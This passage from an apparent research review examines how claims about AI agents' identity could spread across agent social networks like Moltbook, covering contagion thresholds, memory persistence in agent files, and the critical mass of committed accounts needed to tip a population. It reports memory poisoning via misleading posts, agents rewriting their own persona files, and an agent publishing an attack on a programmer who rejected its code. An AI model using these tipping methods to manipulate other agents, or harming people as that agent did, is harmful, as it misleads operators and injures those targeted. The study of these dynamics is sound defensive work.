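| Fadaei and colleagues | Chirper.ai, one year | Agents' gendered language with that of accounts they follow | Influence in weeks 33 to 48 |

Most of these results can be true together. An agent can move away from its own profile without moving closer to any other agent, so the drift that Feng and colleagues report is compatible with a lack of convergence. The Moltbook studies may also have been too short to show influence. Influence on Chirper.ai became clear after more than seven months, while the agents in the retention test on Moltbook were active for less than four weeks on average.

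Memory may also matter, though researchers disagree about what Moltbook agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou say the platform's agents have memory, whereas Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents don't seem to remember their own history. What an agent remembers probably depends on what its operator's program saves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes agents as resistant to their surroundings but highly sensitive to changes in the personality file, SOUL.md, which some agents can edit themselves. An agent that copied a claim into this file might change abruptly, but the change wouldn't show up in an average over thousands of agents.

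Moltbook can also change its agents' behavior without the agents influencing each other. *Form Without Function* traced abrupt shifts in activity to new versions of the platform's instruction files. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the heartbeat checklist. When many agents change in the same week, a new checklist is a plausible cause. Even when the instructions stay the same, observational data can't normally separate sorting from influence, and there is a general proof of this.

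The embeddings used in these studies mainly capture what a text is about, so "agents deserve rights" and "agents deserve no rights" would probably have similar embeddings. Two camps arguing about rights could look like a converging community, and an agent that changed sides might not appear to have changed. The whale conservation experiment showed that agents can adopt causes from one another, but the Moltbook studies don't test whether agents on the platform adopt claims about what they are.

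### What sorting would mean for frame entrepreneurs

If sorting is the main process, a frame entrepreneur could gather a large following without converting anyone. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 agents already tend to write about agents' grievances but are scattered across many forums. One busy account starts a forum on the subject, and 40 of the 50 move there. A visitor would find near-total agreement in that forum, but the platform would still have only 50 agents that write this way.

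Agents joining a community that already suits them would resemble frame bridging, in which a movement reaches people who already sympathise with it. Frame transformation would require some of the other 950 agents to start describing themselves differently.

Sorting can still change what a whole population says if agents that fit in stay longer or post more. Suppose that half of all newcomers suit their forums, and that they differ from the rest in how long they stay and how much they post by as much as in Li, Han and colleagues' data. Once arrivals and departures balance, the agents that fit in would make up 52 per cent of active agents and write 56 per cent of posts, even though none of the other agents had changed.

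Agents that gather in one place may also influence each other later. On Chirper.ai, agents first followed accounts that wrote as they did, and only months later became more like the accounts they followed. Until that happened in the imagined forum, the entrepreneur would have little influence over the members. If the entrepreneur's account disappeared, the 40 agents might scatter again, but they would keep writing about the same grievances.

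## How a single agent adopts a claim and keeps it

The entrepreneur can convert one of the other 950 agents only if that agent reads a claim about what agents are, accepts it, and retains it after the session ends. Researchers have mostly measured acceptance and retention with other kinds of claims, such as weather forecasts.

### One exposure or several

The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy set out the distinction between simple and complex contagion in 2007. In simple contagion, one contact is enough to pass something on, as with a cold or a piece of news. In complex contagion, people need reinforcement from several others, as they often do before joining a risky protest.

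In simple contagion, each neighbour who endorses a claim has an independent chance of passing it on. If that chance is 20 per cent, an agent with one such neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of adopting the claim, rising to 67 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten, so the first neighbour adds the most. In complex contagion, the first neighbour adds almost nothing and the chance of adoption climbs steeply only around some threshold, so plotting it against the number of endorsing neighbours gives an S-shaped curve.

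One account that reached every agent could spread its claim alone under simple contagion, but under complex contagion it would need other accounts that seemed to agree with it. An operator would then have a reason to run several accounts.

### The adoption curve

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured the curve for two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. An agent received a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", followed by the sentence "*k* of your 10 peers have already accepted this as true", with *k* running from 0 to 10. It had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. The researchers did not collect answers. They read the scores that the model gave to the first piece of each word and calculated

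P(adopt) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − d)</sup>),

where *a* is the score for ADOPT and *d* the score for DECLINE. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. The threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability reaches 50 per cent, so an agent at 40 per cent with four peers and 60 per cent with five has a threshold of 4.5.

The curves were S-shaped, and less plausible claims needed more support. Mistral's threshold was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Acceptance also depended on who the peers were. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature with three endorsing peers if they were professional meteorologists, but needed 9.4 if they were "people known for spreading rumors". Mistral rejected even plausible claims endorsed by rumour-spreaders, however many there were.

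The agent's persona had a still larger effect. A credulous Qwen agent adopted both plausible and implausible claims when a single peer asserted them, while agents with sceptical or "hardened" personas adopted nothing even when all ten peers agreed. The same model can therefore show something close to simple contagion, complex contagion or no contagion, depending on the few lines its operator writes to define the persona.

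The S-shape is less informative than it looks, because the formula turns any steady rise in the difference between the scores into an S. The standard persona also included the line "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which nearly defines a threshold, so the agents were partly following instructions. The shifts in the threshold are better evidence because they come from comparing conditions.

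Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that plausibility, source and persona all work through one quantity, coherence, which is how well a claim fits what the agent already accepts. They measured thresholds for 27 combinations of the three, subtracted each claim's average threshold, and found that a single statistical component explained 98 per cent of the remaining variation. But after that subtraction, a single component would explain 100 per cent of the variation for any three influences that simply add together, whether or not coherence was involved.

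They also changed the agent's prior beliefs directly, which is a better test. When the prompt included a statement that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap, Qwen needed substantially more endorsers before it accepted 22°C. With Mistral, editing one sentence about the source's track record changed the number of endorsers needed by up to 8.9.

### How a claim spreads and stays

The researchers then linked 30 agents in a network, with an average of six neighbours each. The network was either clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another, or random, so that they seldom were. The researchers made 12 per cent of the agents believers. In each of 15 rounds, every undecided agent decided again whether to believe the claim, based on the share of its neighbours that believed it.

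On average, the claim reached 67 per cent of agents in the clustered network and 43 per cent in the random one. Several early believers in a cluster can influence the same undecided agent, whereas scattered believers each meet a different agent and may persuade none of them. A claim of this kind might therefore spread further in a small forum whose members read one another than in a large general feed.

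Chance also mattered. Under identical conditions, the same claim at an intermediate level of plausibility sometimes took over the population and sometimes hardly spread. A frame's success on a real platform is therefore weak evidence that it was better made than its rivals.

In another test, agents could also drop the claim. A believer's prompt began "You currently believe this claim" and gave the number of peers that still accepted it, and the agent answered MAINTAIN or ABANDON. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually raised the share of permanent believers, which never abandoned the claim, from zero to 40 per cent, then lowered it back to zero. An implausible claim took over only under considerable pressure from them, but once it had, the whole population still accepted it after they were gone.

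This is hysteresis, in which a state persists after the pressure that produced it has gone. With no permanent believers, the population could either hold the claim or not, depending on its past. The gap between the results when the number of permanent believers was rising and when it was falling was widest for the least plausible claim, which was the hardest to establish but, once established, was as stable as the others.

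In an example with invented numbers, an agent has ten neighbours and the claim is "We agents are watched without limit". The agent's chance of adopting the claim follows an S-curve with a threshold of five neighbours, and its chance of keeping the claim follows an S-curve with a threshold of one neighbour.

| Neighbours that endorse the claim | Chance of adopting it | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
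| 1 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

At first, three neighbours endorse the claim, and the agent almost certainly declines it. When four more endorse it, the agent almost certainly adopts it. When those four later stop endorsing it, the agent has a 98 per cent chance of keeping the claim, even though only three endorsers remain, as at the start.

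The example also shows that a threshold protects an agent less when the agent decides repeatedly. With four endorsers, the agent has only a 12 per cent chance of adopting the claim each time it decides. If it decides afresh 15 times, as agents did in the spreading experiment, the chance that it adopts the claim at least once is 85 per cent (1 − 0.88<sup>15</sup>). An agent that checks a feed every half hour could decide 15 times in a working day. The calculation assumes that each decision is independent, which would be wrong if the agent had saved its earlier refusals.

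Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents kept the claim, but their experiment did little to test that persistence. Once everyone had accepted the claim, each agent read that all ten peers still agreed, and nobody offered a rival claim or a reason for doubt. The prompt also contained the belief, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would have remembered it on its own.

Both models are also much smaller than the versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini that, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), power agents on Moltbook. The two smaller models answered in one word, without reasoning first. A larger model that reasons before answering might have quite different thresholds.

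### Claims about what agents are

Banerjee and Moghaddas used only forecasts of temperatures and commuting times. They chose temperatures partly because claims about them have no moral content. They warn that the results may not carry over to morally charged beliefs, so any application to identity claims is a guess.

If coherence matters, identity claims should need widely different amounts of support. "We agents forget everything between sessions" matches descriptions of AI models in their training data, so one or two endorsers might be enough. "We agents suffer when operators delete our notes" may conflict with a model's training to disclaim feelings and therefore need more. An agent's instructions could also raise or lower the threshold. The line "You're becoming someone" in OpenClaw's default personality file might make a claim about agents' inner lives easier to accept, while an operator's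 description of the agent as a billing tool would probably make it harder.

The order of claims could matter too. Once an agent accepts that companies log its conversations, "agents are watched" may fit better with what it already believes, and after that, so may "agents need protection from being watched". A frame entrepreneur could therefore work toward a frame transformation in several smaller steps. The experiments covered only one claim at a time, so they can't show whether this would work.

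It is also unclear whom an agent would treat as an expert on agents. It might see other agents as authorities on their own condition, or it might treat unknown forum accounts much as Qwen treated people who spread rumours.

### How a claim gets into an agent's files

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model's only memory is what the program saves to disk. OpenClaw can keep a claim from the feed in several places.

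| Place | Contents | When the program loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Session history | What the agent has read and written since the last reset | Every turn, in full or as a summary |
| Daily notes | Observations and running context | Today's and yesterday's after a reset, others when the agent searches |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start of a session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, boundaries and tone | At the start of a session |

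Suppose an agent finds the post about being watched while running a scheduled check, and writes in its daily notes that agents are watched. The program loads the note the next morning. A few days later, the agent tidies its notes and copies the line into MEMORY.md. Later it adds "I am one of the watched" to SOUL.md, which OpenClaw places in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede everything else the model reads. The agent could now write as a member of a watched group without seeing another post about it.

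Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, tested most of this path on a private copy of Moltbook. They exposed OpenClaw agents to misleading posts about software security, finance and academic references. The posts contained no hidden commands, but they misled agents later in the same session in up to 61 per cent of cases. Apparent consensus had the strongest effect, which fits the idea that agents respond to how many peers agree. Agents saved the false information to their long-term notes in up to 91 per cent of cases, and it influenced later sessions in up to 76 per cent.

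These are the highest rates in any condition, and they concern practical advice rather than identity. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also point out that a saved claim can lose its source and later look like the agent's own knowledge. The agent then has no reason to distrust the claim, even if it would have distrusted it as a rumour.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a design that could also test identity claims. An agent holds one conversation, then starts a second session with access to the saved files but not to the first conversation. If a claim from the first session affects the second, the agent must have gotten it from the files. Researchers could put "we agents are watched" into the first session, ask the agent to describe itself in the second, and then delete the saved line to see whether the description changes back.

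SOUL.md is probably the most important of these files for identity, since the agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* responded to it far more than to other agents. *When Agents Talk* treats such files as human-written settings that let the operator determine what an agent believes. But OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell its user about any change.

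Agents on Moltbook have often already changed at least one of their own files. According to *Form Without Function*, the platform's installation instructions have the agent update HEARTBEAT.md, its list of recurring tasks, to include regular visits to Moltbook.

Joining Moltbook may have changed one agent's persona. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and guessed that some lines in its files had changed after it joined Moltbook, but could not say which model had written them. This evidence is weak because there is no record of the edits and the operator had a reason to blame the platform.

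### Identities that agents rewrite themselves

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of record that is missing in the Rathbun case. The researchers placed 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with too little water. Each character had a fixed original profile and a current profile that it could change, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.

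The agents rated their own memories from 1 to 10 for importance. When the ratings of new memories reached a set total, the program showed the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and asked whether it wanted to revise the current profile.

Few agents revised their profiles. In three runs of 40 rounds, five agents did so at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150, or 8 out of 75 in total. In three longer runs, of up to 300 rounds, 17 out of 75 changed their moral boundaries. Many agents died of thirst before they had enough memories to reflect on. The prompt's remark that "most reflections change nothing" probably also discouraged revision, although showing an agent two versions of itself may have encouraged it.

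Across the nine long runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about deceiving themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompts did not mention self-deception. The theme may come from the model's training or from the request to compare two profiles, and Ng and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Either could make the same idea appear in many agents' profiles without any agent copying it from another.

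Ng and colleagues hypothesised that identity changes spread through social contact, so that similar revisions would follow the network of interactions between agents. They planned to compare the revisions with that network but have not yet done so. Their results show that agents sometimes rewrite their own descriptions, but not whether other agents can cause them to.

### Whether Moltbook agents remember

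Moltbook studies disagree about agents' memory partly because they mean different things by it. Li, Li and Zhou attribute the lack of consensus to missing "shared social memory", meaning a record common to the whole society. Each agent could still keep its own notes. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* describes memory files as optional and notes that they seldom hold everything an agent has read.

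OpenClaw's documentation suggests that whether an agent keeps a claim also depends on the software's version and settings. In early 2026, the program didn't load an agent's daily notes automatically, so the agent had to follow an instruction to read them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that memory between sessions was "fairly unreliable" in practice. An operator can also run each scheduled check in a fresh session, or without the workspace files, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. With both options on, an agent would visit Moltbook without its earlier conversations, its long-term notes or its SOUL.md.

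Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the 24 January version of OpenClaw, and later versions make it harder for a post to become a lasting memory. By July, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the program labelled notes by origin, and the automatic process that updates MEMORY.md excluded material from scheduled checks and outside sources. The developers acknowledge that text an agent derives from a web page while answering its operator can still count as the operator's own.

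These rules may not protect SOUL.md. According to the *Memory architecture* page, only humans write instruction files, which seems to conflict with the invitation in the SOUL.md template for the agent to update that file. If agents can update it, a claim may get into SOUL.md, the file that matters most for identity, more easily than into the long-term notes.

Hysteresis depends on this kind of storage. In the example with ten neighbours, when three neighbours still endorse the claim, an agent with the claim in its notes has a 98 per cent chance of keeping it. An agent without notes treats the claim as new and has a 2 per cent chance of accepting it. If most agents on a platform save little, a frame entrepreneur has to keep posting to maintain agreement, which should fade soon after the posts stop. If many agents save the claim, it would remain in files on their operators' machines even if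 Moltbook banned the entrepreneur's account, and Moltbook cannot see or edit those files.

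## How large a committed minority must be to change a population

One persistent account can't convert an agent that needs five endorsing neighbours before it accepts a claim. But it may convert a few agents with lower thresholds, which then count as endorsers for the rest. Whether this chain reaction spreads depends partly on how many agents promote the claim from the start and never give it up. These agents are a committed minority, and the critical mass is the smallest such minority that overturns what a population has settled on.

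Researchers have mostly measured critical mass, the size a committed minority must reach to change a population, using words and one-line opinions. In populations of language models, some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and others persisted no matter how many committed agents there were.

### The naming game

The usual tool is the naming game, a model in which simulated agents settle on a name for something without a leader. Suppose that everyone on a platform calls the court ruling about chat logs a "logging order", except for a few committed agents that always call it a "glass ruling". At each step the model picks a speaker and a listener at random and applies these rules:

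- The speaker uses a name it knows, and picks at random if it knows both.
- If the listener already knows that name, both agents forget the other one.
- If the listener doesn't know the name, it adds it to the one it has.
- Committed agents never change.

An ordinary agent that hears "glass ruling" for the first time knows both names. It will probably hear the old name, "logging order", next and forget the new one. But while it knows both, it uses the new name half the time when it speaks, which makes other agents a little more likely to pick it up too. These agents soon return to the old name unless the committed minority is large enough for the new name to spread to the rest of the population.

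Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, calculated the dividing line for a simpler version in which only the listener changes. If a share *p* of the agents is committed, the share that still knows only the old name can settle at

y = [2(1 − p) + √(p² − 14p + 1)] / 3.

When 5 per cent of agents are committed, *y* is 82 per cent and the old name survives. Once *p* passes 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2 per cent, the number under the root is negative, so the old name can no longer settle at any level and the whole population adopts the new one.

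A committed minority must make up about 10 per cent of a population to change it when both agents in an interaction update, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review by Andrea Baronchelli. The threshold is between 10 and 40 per cent if agents differ in how committed they are.

A minority below the threshold could still convert the whole population through a long run of luck. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that the time to consensus grows exponentially with population size when the minority is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. Doubling a large population therefore roughly squares the time to consensus if the minority is too small, but adds only a little if it is large enough.

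The threshold also depends on how readily agents drop a name. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, simulated the game on records of who met whom among 327 people at a French high school. Agents talked in groups of two to five, and when a group could agree on a name, its members forgot the other name only about a third of the time. A single committed agent, 0.3 per cent of the population, took over in about 95 per cent of runs. When members always forgot the other name after a possible agreement, a single committed agent failed to take over. Slow forgetting probably hurts the majority more, because its members remember the new name when they would otherwise have dropped it.

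### Critical mass among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran a naming game with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both of them the same face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different name.

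In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the group, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players adopted it. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name spread widely only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues explain the sharp change with a model in which players choose the name that has worked best with their last dozen or so partners. If 21 per cent of partners use the new name, a player with a memory of 12 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of having heard it more often than the old one. If 25 per cent use it, the chance is about 1.4 per cent. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to switch. In large populations, the model's threshold for the committed minority is 24.3 per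 cent.

Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere. Their players had no attachment to the name they gave up, whereas people are often emotionally committed to established behaviour. But when the researchers built a preference for the old name into their model, the minority needed to be only slightly larger.

Estimates from outside the laboratory vary much more. Iacopini and colleagues cite suggested thresholds of 30 to nearly 40 per cent for women in corporate leadership, and a study of changes in written English and Spanish in which 0.3 per cent was enough. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody can check whether the changes would have happened without the minority. The 0.3 per cent may also have included people whose writing reached very many readers.

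### Conventions among language models

The first test of this kind with language models was *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which appeared as a preprint in 2024. The researchers ran populations of 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and the agent's last five interactions, but nothing about belonging to a population.

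All four models formed conventions without a leader. With three of them, the whole population was using one letter by the fifteenth round (a round has as many interactions as there are agents). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. Given a choice between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had not yet played chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance, but M became the convention in all 40 runs.

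The preference developed from how agents responded to their first few partners. Agents that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that history, agents chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. A difference like this gives M a small early advantage, which the game then amplifies.

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured critical mass by starting populations in full agreement on one letter and adding agents that always used the other.

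| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

One committed agent, 2 per cent of the population, was enough to change the Llama 3 population's convention to the letter it already tended to favour. Changing it in the other direction took six times as many committed agents. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

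The percentages are rough because one agent is 4 per cent of a population of 24, and the researchers ran each condition at most ten times. For every model except Llama 3, they also required the change to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Population size also matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions. This let them simulate large populations without running the model again. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference. Among the population sizes for which the researchers plotted runs over time, "African" won 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size and every run at the largest.

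In most of the cases tested, chance decided some outcomes in small populations but none in large ones. For some pairs of words, a population of two was enough to eliminate the effect of chance, while for others it took about 10,000 agents. A safety test on a single agent or a group of ten may therefore wrongly predict what thousands of copies will settle on.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to critical mass in large populations, using sets of words such as names of emotions. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were. Critical mass therefore depends on both the established convention and its replacement.

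A population that resists a direct change may still change indirectly. Flint and colleagues found that moving a population to a third word first, and then to the target, sometimes required fewer committed agents in total than changing it directly. This was true of fewer than 10 per cent of the routes with one intermediate word. An identity claim could spread in similar stages, but the study covered only words that earned agents equal points, in populations that all ran on the same model.

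### Conformity in stated opinions

Players of the naming game earn points for agreeing, but an agent that describes itself on a forum usually gains nothing by matching the others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such points in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave nine language models 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "gun control" and "gun rights". At each step, one of 50 agents read a list of what all the others supported and stated which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and didn't see its own earlier answer.

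The balance of opinion is *m*, the number of agents that support opinion A minus the number that support B, divided by the total. It is 1 when all support A, 0 when they are evenly split and −1 when all support B. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose A followed the curve

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

β measures conformity, or how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* is the agent's bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time in an evenly split group. If 95 per cent of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 4 per cent of the time.

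A population can therefore get stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose from an even start. The balance of opinion stops changing when agents choose A at the same rate as they already support it, which means that

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose the agents lean towards A, so that *h* is positive. A majority for B can last only if this equation has a solution with *m* below zero. On a graph, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] must then cross the straight line *m* somewhere on the negative side. As the bias grows, the curve moves until it only touches the line. At that point the two have the same slope:

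β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value of *m* back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a majority for B can last:

h = s − artanh(s)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, no such majority can last. The following values come from the formulas.

| Conformity (β) | Largest bias towards A at which B can persist | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group at that bias |
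|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

When β is 3, agents that would choose A more than nine times out of ten in a balanced group can remain stuck on B. De Marzo and colleagues started populations with 95 per cent of agents on the less favoured side, and the formula correctly separated the pairs for which the population stayed there from those for which it returned to the favoured side. More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini, also a small model.

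The researchers call the stuck state "collective misalignment", meaning that a group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This state need not conflict with human values. For example, a population of agents that prefers cats but is stuck on dogs would count as misaligned.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. If there are *z* stubborn agents for each ordinary one, and all of them support B, the balance that agents see is

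(m − z) / (1 + z).

The next table applies this to a population that has settled on A, with β at 2. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Ordinary agents' bias | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group | Stubborn agents needed per 100 ordinary ones | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 towards A | 69% | 40 | 28% |
| 0.1 towards A | 60% | 28 | 22% |
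| None | 50% | 19 | 16% |
| 0.1 towards B | 40% | 11 | 10% |
| 0.2 towards B | 31% | 4 | 4% |

As in the naming game, a small minority succeeds mainly when it promotes what the other agents already lean towards. Stronger conformity makes an established opinion harder to overturn. With no bias and β at 3, the minority must be about 24 per cent of all agents instead of 16 per cent.

In the main example, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones. The stubborn agents therefore made up 41 per cent of the total, a large share, although the abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents". The ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones had gone, an example of hysteresis. When the established opinion was "renewable energy", even 225 stubborn agents, or 82 per cent of the total, had no lasting effect.

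Neither example shows the smallest number that would have worked. To find the thresholds, the researchers raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents between 0 and 30 on each side. The results agreed well with the theory, and in some cases fewer than 10 per cent were enough. This method can't detect a threshold above 30 stubborn agents, or 37.5 per cent of the total. It may also overestimate some thresholds, because the agents together made only about 75 choices before the number changed again.

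The experiment probably encouraged conformity, because agents saw only a list of positions, without any arguments. Rewording the prompt didn't change the shape of the curve, but it could move a pair from one side of the limit to the other. However, in tests with up to 500 agents, conformity held steady or rose as groups grew, while bias tended to fall. These results suggest that larger groups are at least as likely to get stuck.

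### Where the committed agents are

In all these experiments with language models, every agent was equally likely to meet or see every other. On real platforms, some agents have far more contacts than others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks and measured the critical mass for 11 pairs of words. The agents' choices followed probabilities taken from four language models.

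In the most unequal network, the median critical mass was 35 per cent when the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 3 per cent when they had the most contacts. This order held in every condition.

Networks also tended to lower the critical mass when committed agents were placed at random. In populations based on Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the favoured word was 29 per cent when everyone could meet, but 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed contacts. With Llama, however, the share rose from 24 to 31 per cent. Tests in which everyone can meet may therefore overstate a population's resilience, but not necessarily for every model.

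These differences by position largely disappear when we count interactions instead of agents. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents in the unequal network had about 55 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6. If pairs form along randomly chosen links, as in the study's main simulations, an agent's share of interactions is proportional to its number of contacts. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes this.

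| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass, share of agents | Approximate share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | Most contacts | 2.6% | 16% |
| Very unequal | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Very unequal | Fewest contacts | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly equal | Most contacts | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | Fewest contacts | 15.4% | 13% |

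Within each network, the committed agents needed about the same share of interactions wherever they were. The table compares medians across models and words, so the shares may match less closely in individual cases.

Mistry and colleagues found the same pattern in the original naming game when some agents speak far more than others. If the committed agents are chosen at random, they must make up 7.2 per cent of the population. If they are the most active agents, 0.1 per cent is enough in theory and about 0.2 per cent in simulations. According to the equations, the most active 0.1 per cent send 7.2 per cent of the messages, the same share that a random 7.2 per cent of agents would send on average.

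This suggests that a platform could become more resilient by capping each account at a small share of what others read. A few accounts would then have to recruit or create many more to reach the critical mass. The cap would do little against an operator who can register hundreds of accounts.

A fixed threshold is less meaningful when committed agents move around. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated this without language models in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. Committed agents swapped places with their neighbours, and ordinary agents copied the local majority. In many settings the committed agents eventually converted everyone, and more movement made this happen faster. A minority that seems too small in a short experiment may therefore only need more time. Accounts that post in one forum after another might have a similar effect,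 although agents on a real platform don't simply copy their neighbours.

### Exposure on Moltbook

In one two-week sample from Moltbook, 136 accounts wrote 31 per cent of the posts. If all 136 promoted the same description of agents, and agents saw posts in proportion to how many each account wrote, these accounts' posts would make up 31 per cent of what agents saw. That is above the 25 per cent that was enough in the experiment with people. There is no evidence that these accounts act together or have a common message.

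Whether the minority making identity claims exceeds these thresholds depends on which posts one counts. In Cha and Kim's sample, the two most frequent posters of strong claims wrote 44 per cent of all strong claims, which is above most of the thresholds. But those claims were only about 2.5 per cent of all posts in the sample, which is below nearly all of the thresholds. Every message in the naming game contains one name or the other, so the model has no equivalent of a post, such as one about software, that says nothing about what agents are.

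The 44 per cent figure applies if agents treat such posts as neutral, but the 2.5 per cent figure is closer if each ordinary post reminds them that agents are tools for getting work done. The experiments don't show which case holds, because agents in them always had to choose between two options.

It is also uncertain whether ten posts from one account influence agents as much as one post from each of ten accounts. De Marzo and colleagues argue that a minority can appear larger by producing more content, because agents respond to the opinions they observe. But their experiment didn't test this, since it listed every agent once, under a random name. The naming games were anonymous, so an agent couldn't tell when it met the same committed partner again. Moltbook posts carry the author's name, so an agent may notice that several similar posts come from one account and count them as one endorsement.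 If it doesn't notice, it may take them for a consensus.

### From words and opinions to identity claims

The 100 opinion pairs resemble identity claims more than new words do, but none is about what AI agents are. One pair sets "only humans have rights" against "corporate personhood", and another includes strict regulation of AI.

Identity claims also don't exclude one another the way competing names do. An agent can accept that "we agents are watched" and still describe itself as a tool. Such a claim could spread more easily because an agent doesn't have to give up anything to accept it. But a population may then repeat the claim while keeping its earlier description of itself, and a frame transformation would require replacing that description.

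Training a model to disclaim feelings may bias it strongly against the claim "we agents suffer". Even a large majority of stubborn agents promoting that claim might then have no lasting effect, as with fossil fuels in the renewable energy example. Models may have little bias either way on whether agents should be able to read their own logs, so a smaller minority might settle that question for a whole population.

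The populations in these experiments were also more uniform than Moltbook's. Each ran on a single model, whereas Moltbook's agents run on several and have different instructions and notes. A mixed population might be more stable, because some agents would resist changes that others accept. It might also be easier to change in steps, if the agents that switch first add to the pressure on the rest. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models lean the same way on most of the opinion pairs tested, which limits how much a mixture would protect against change.

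Most of the models tested are well behind those available in late 2026. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to conform more within three model families, although the difference was large in only one. If newer models conform more, a few accounts would have a harder time overturning an established self-description, but once a new one took hold, it would also be harder to reverse.

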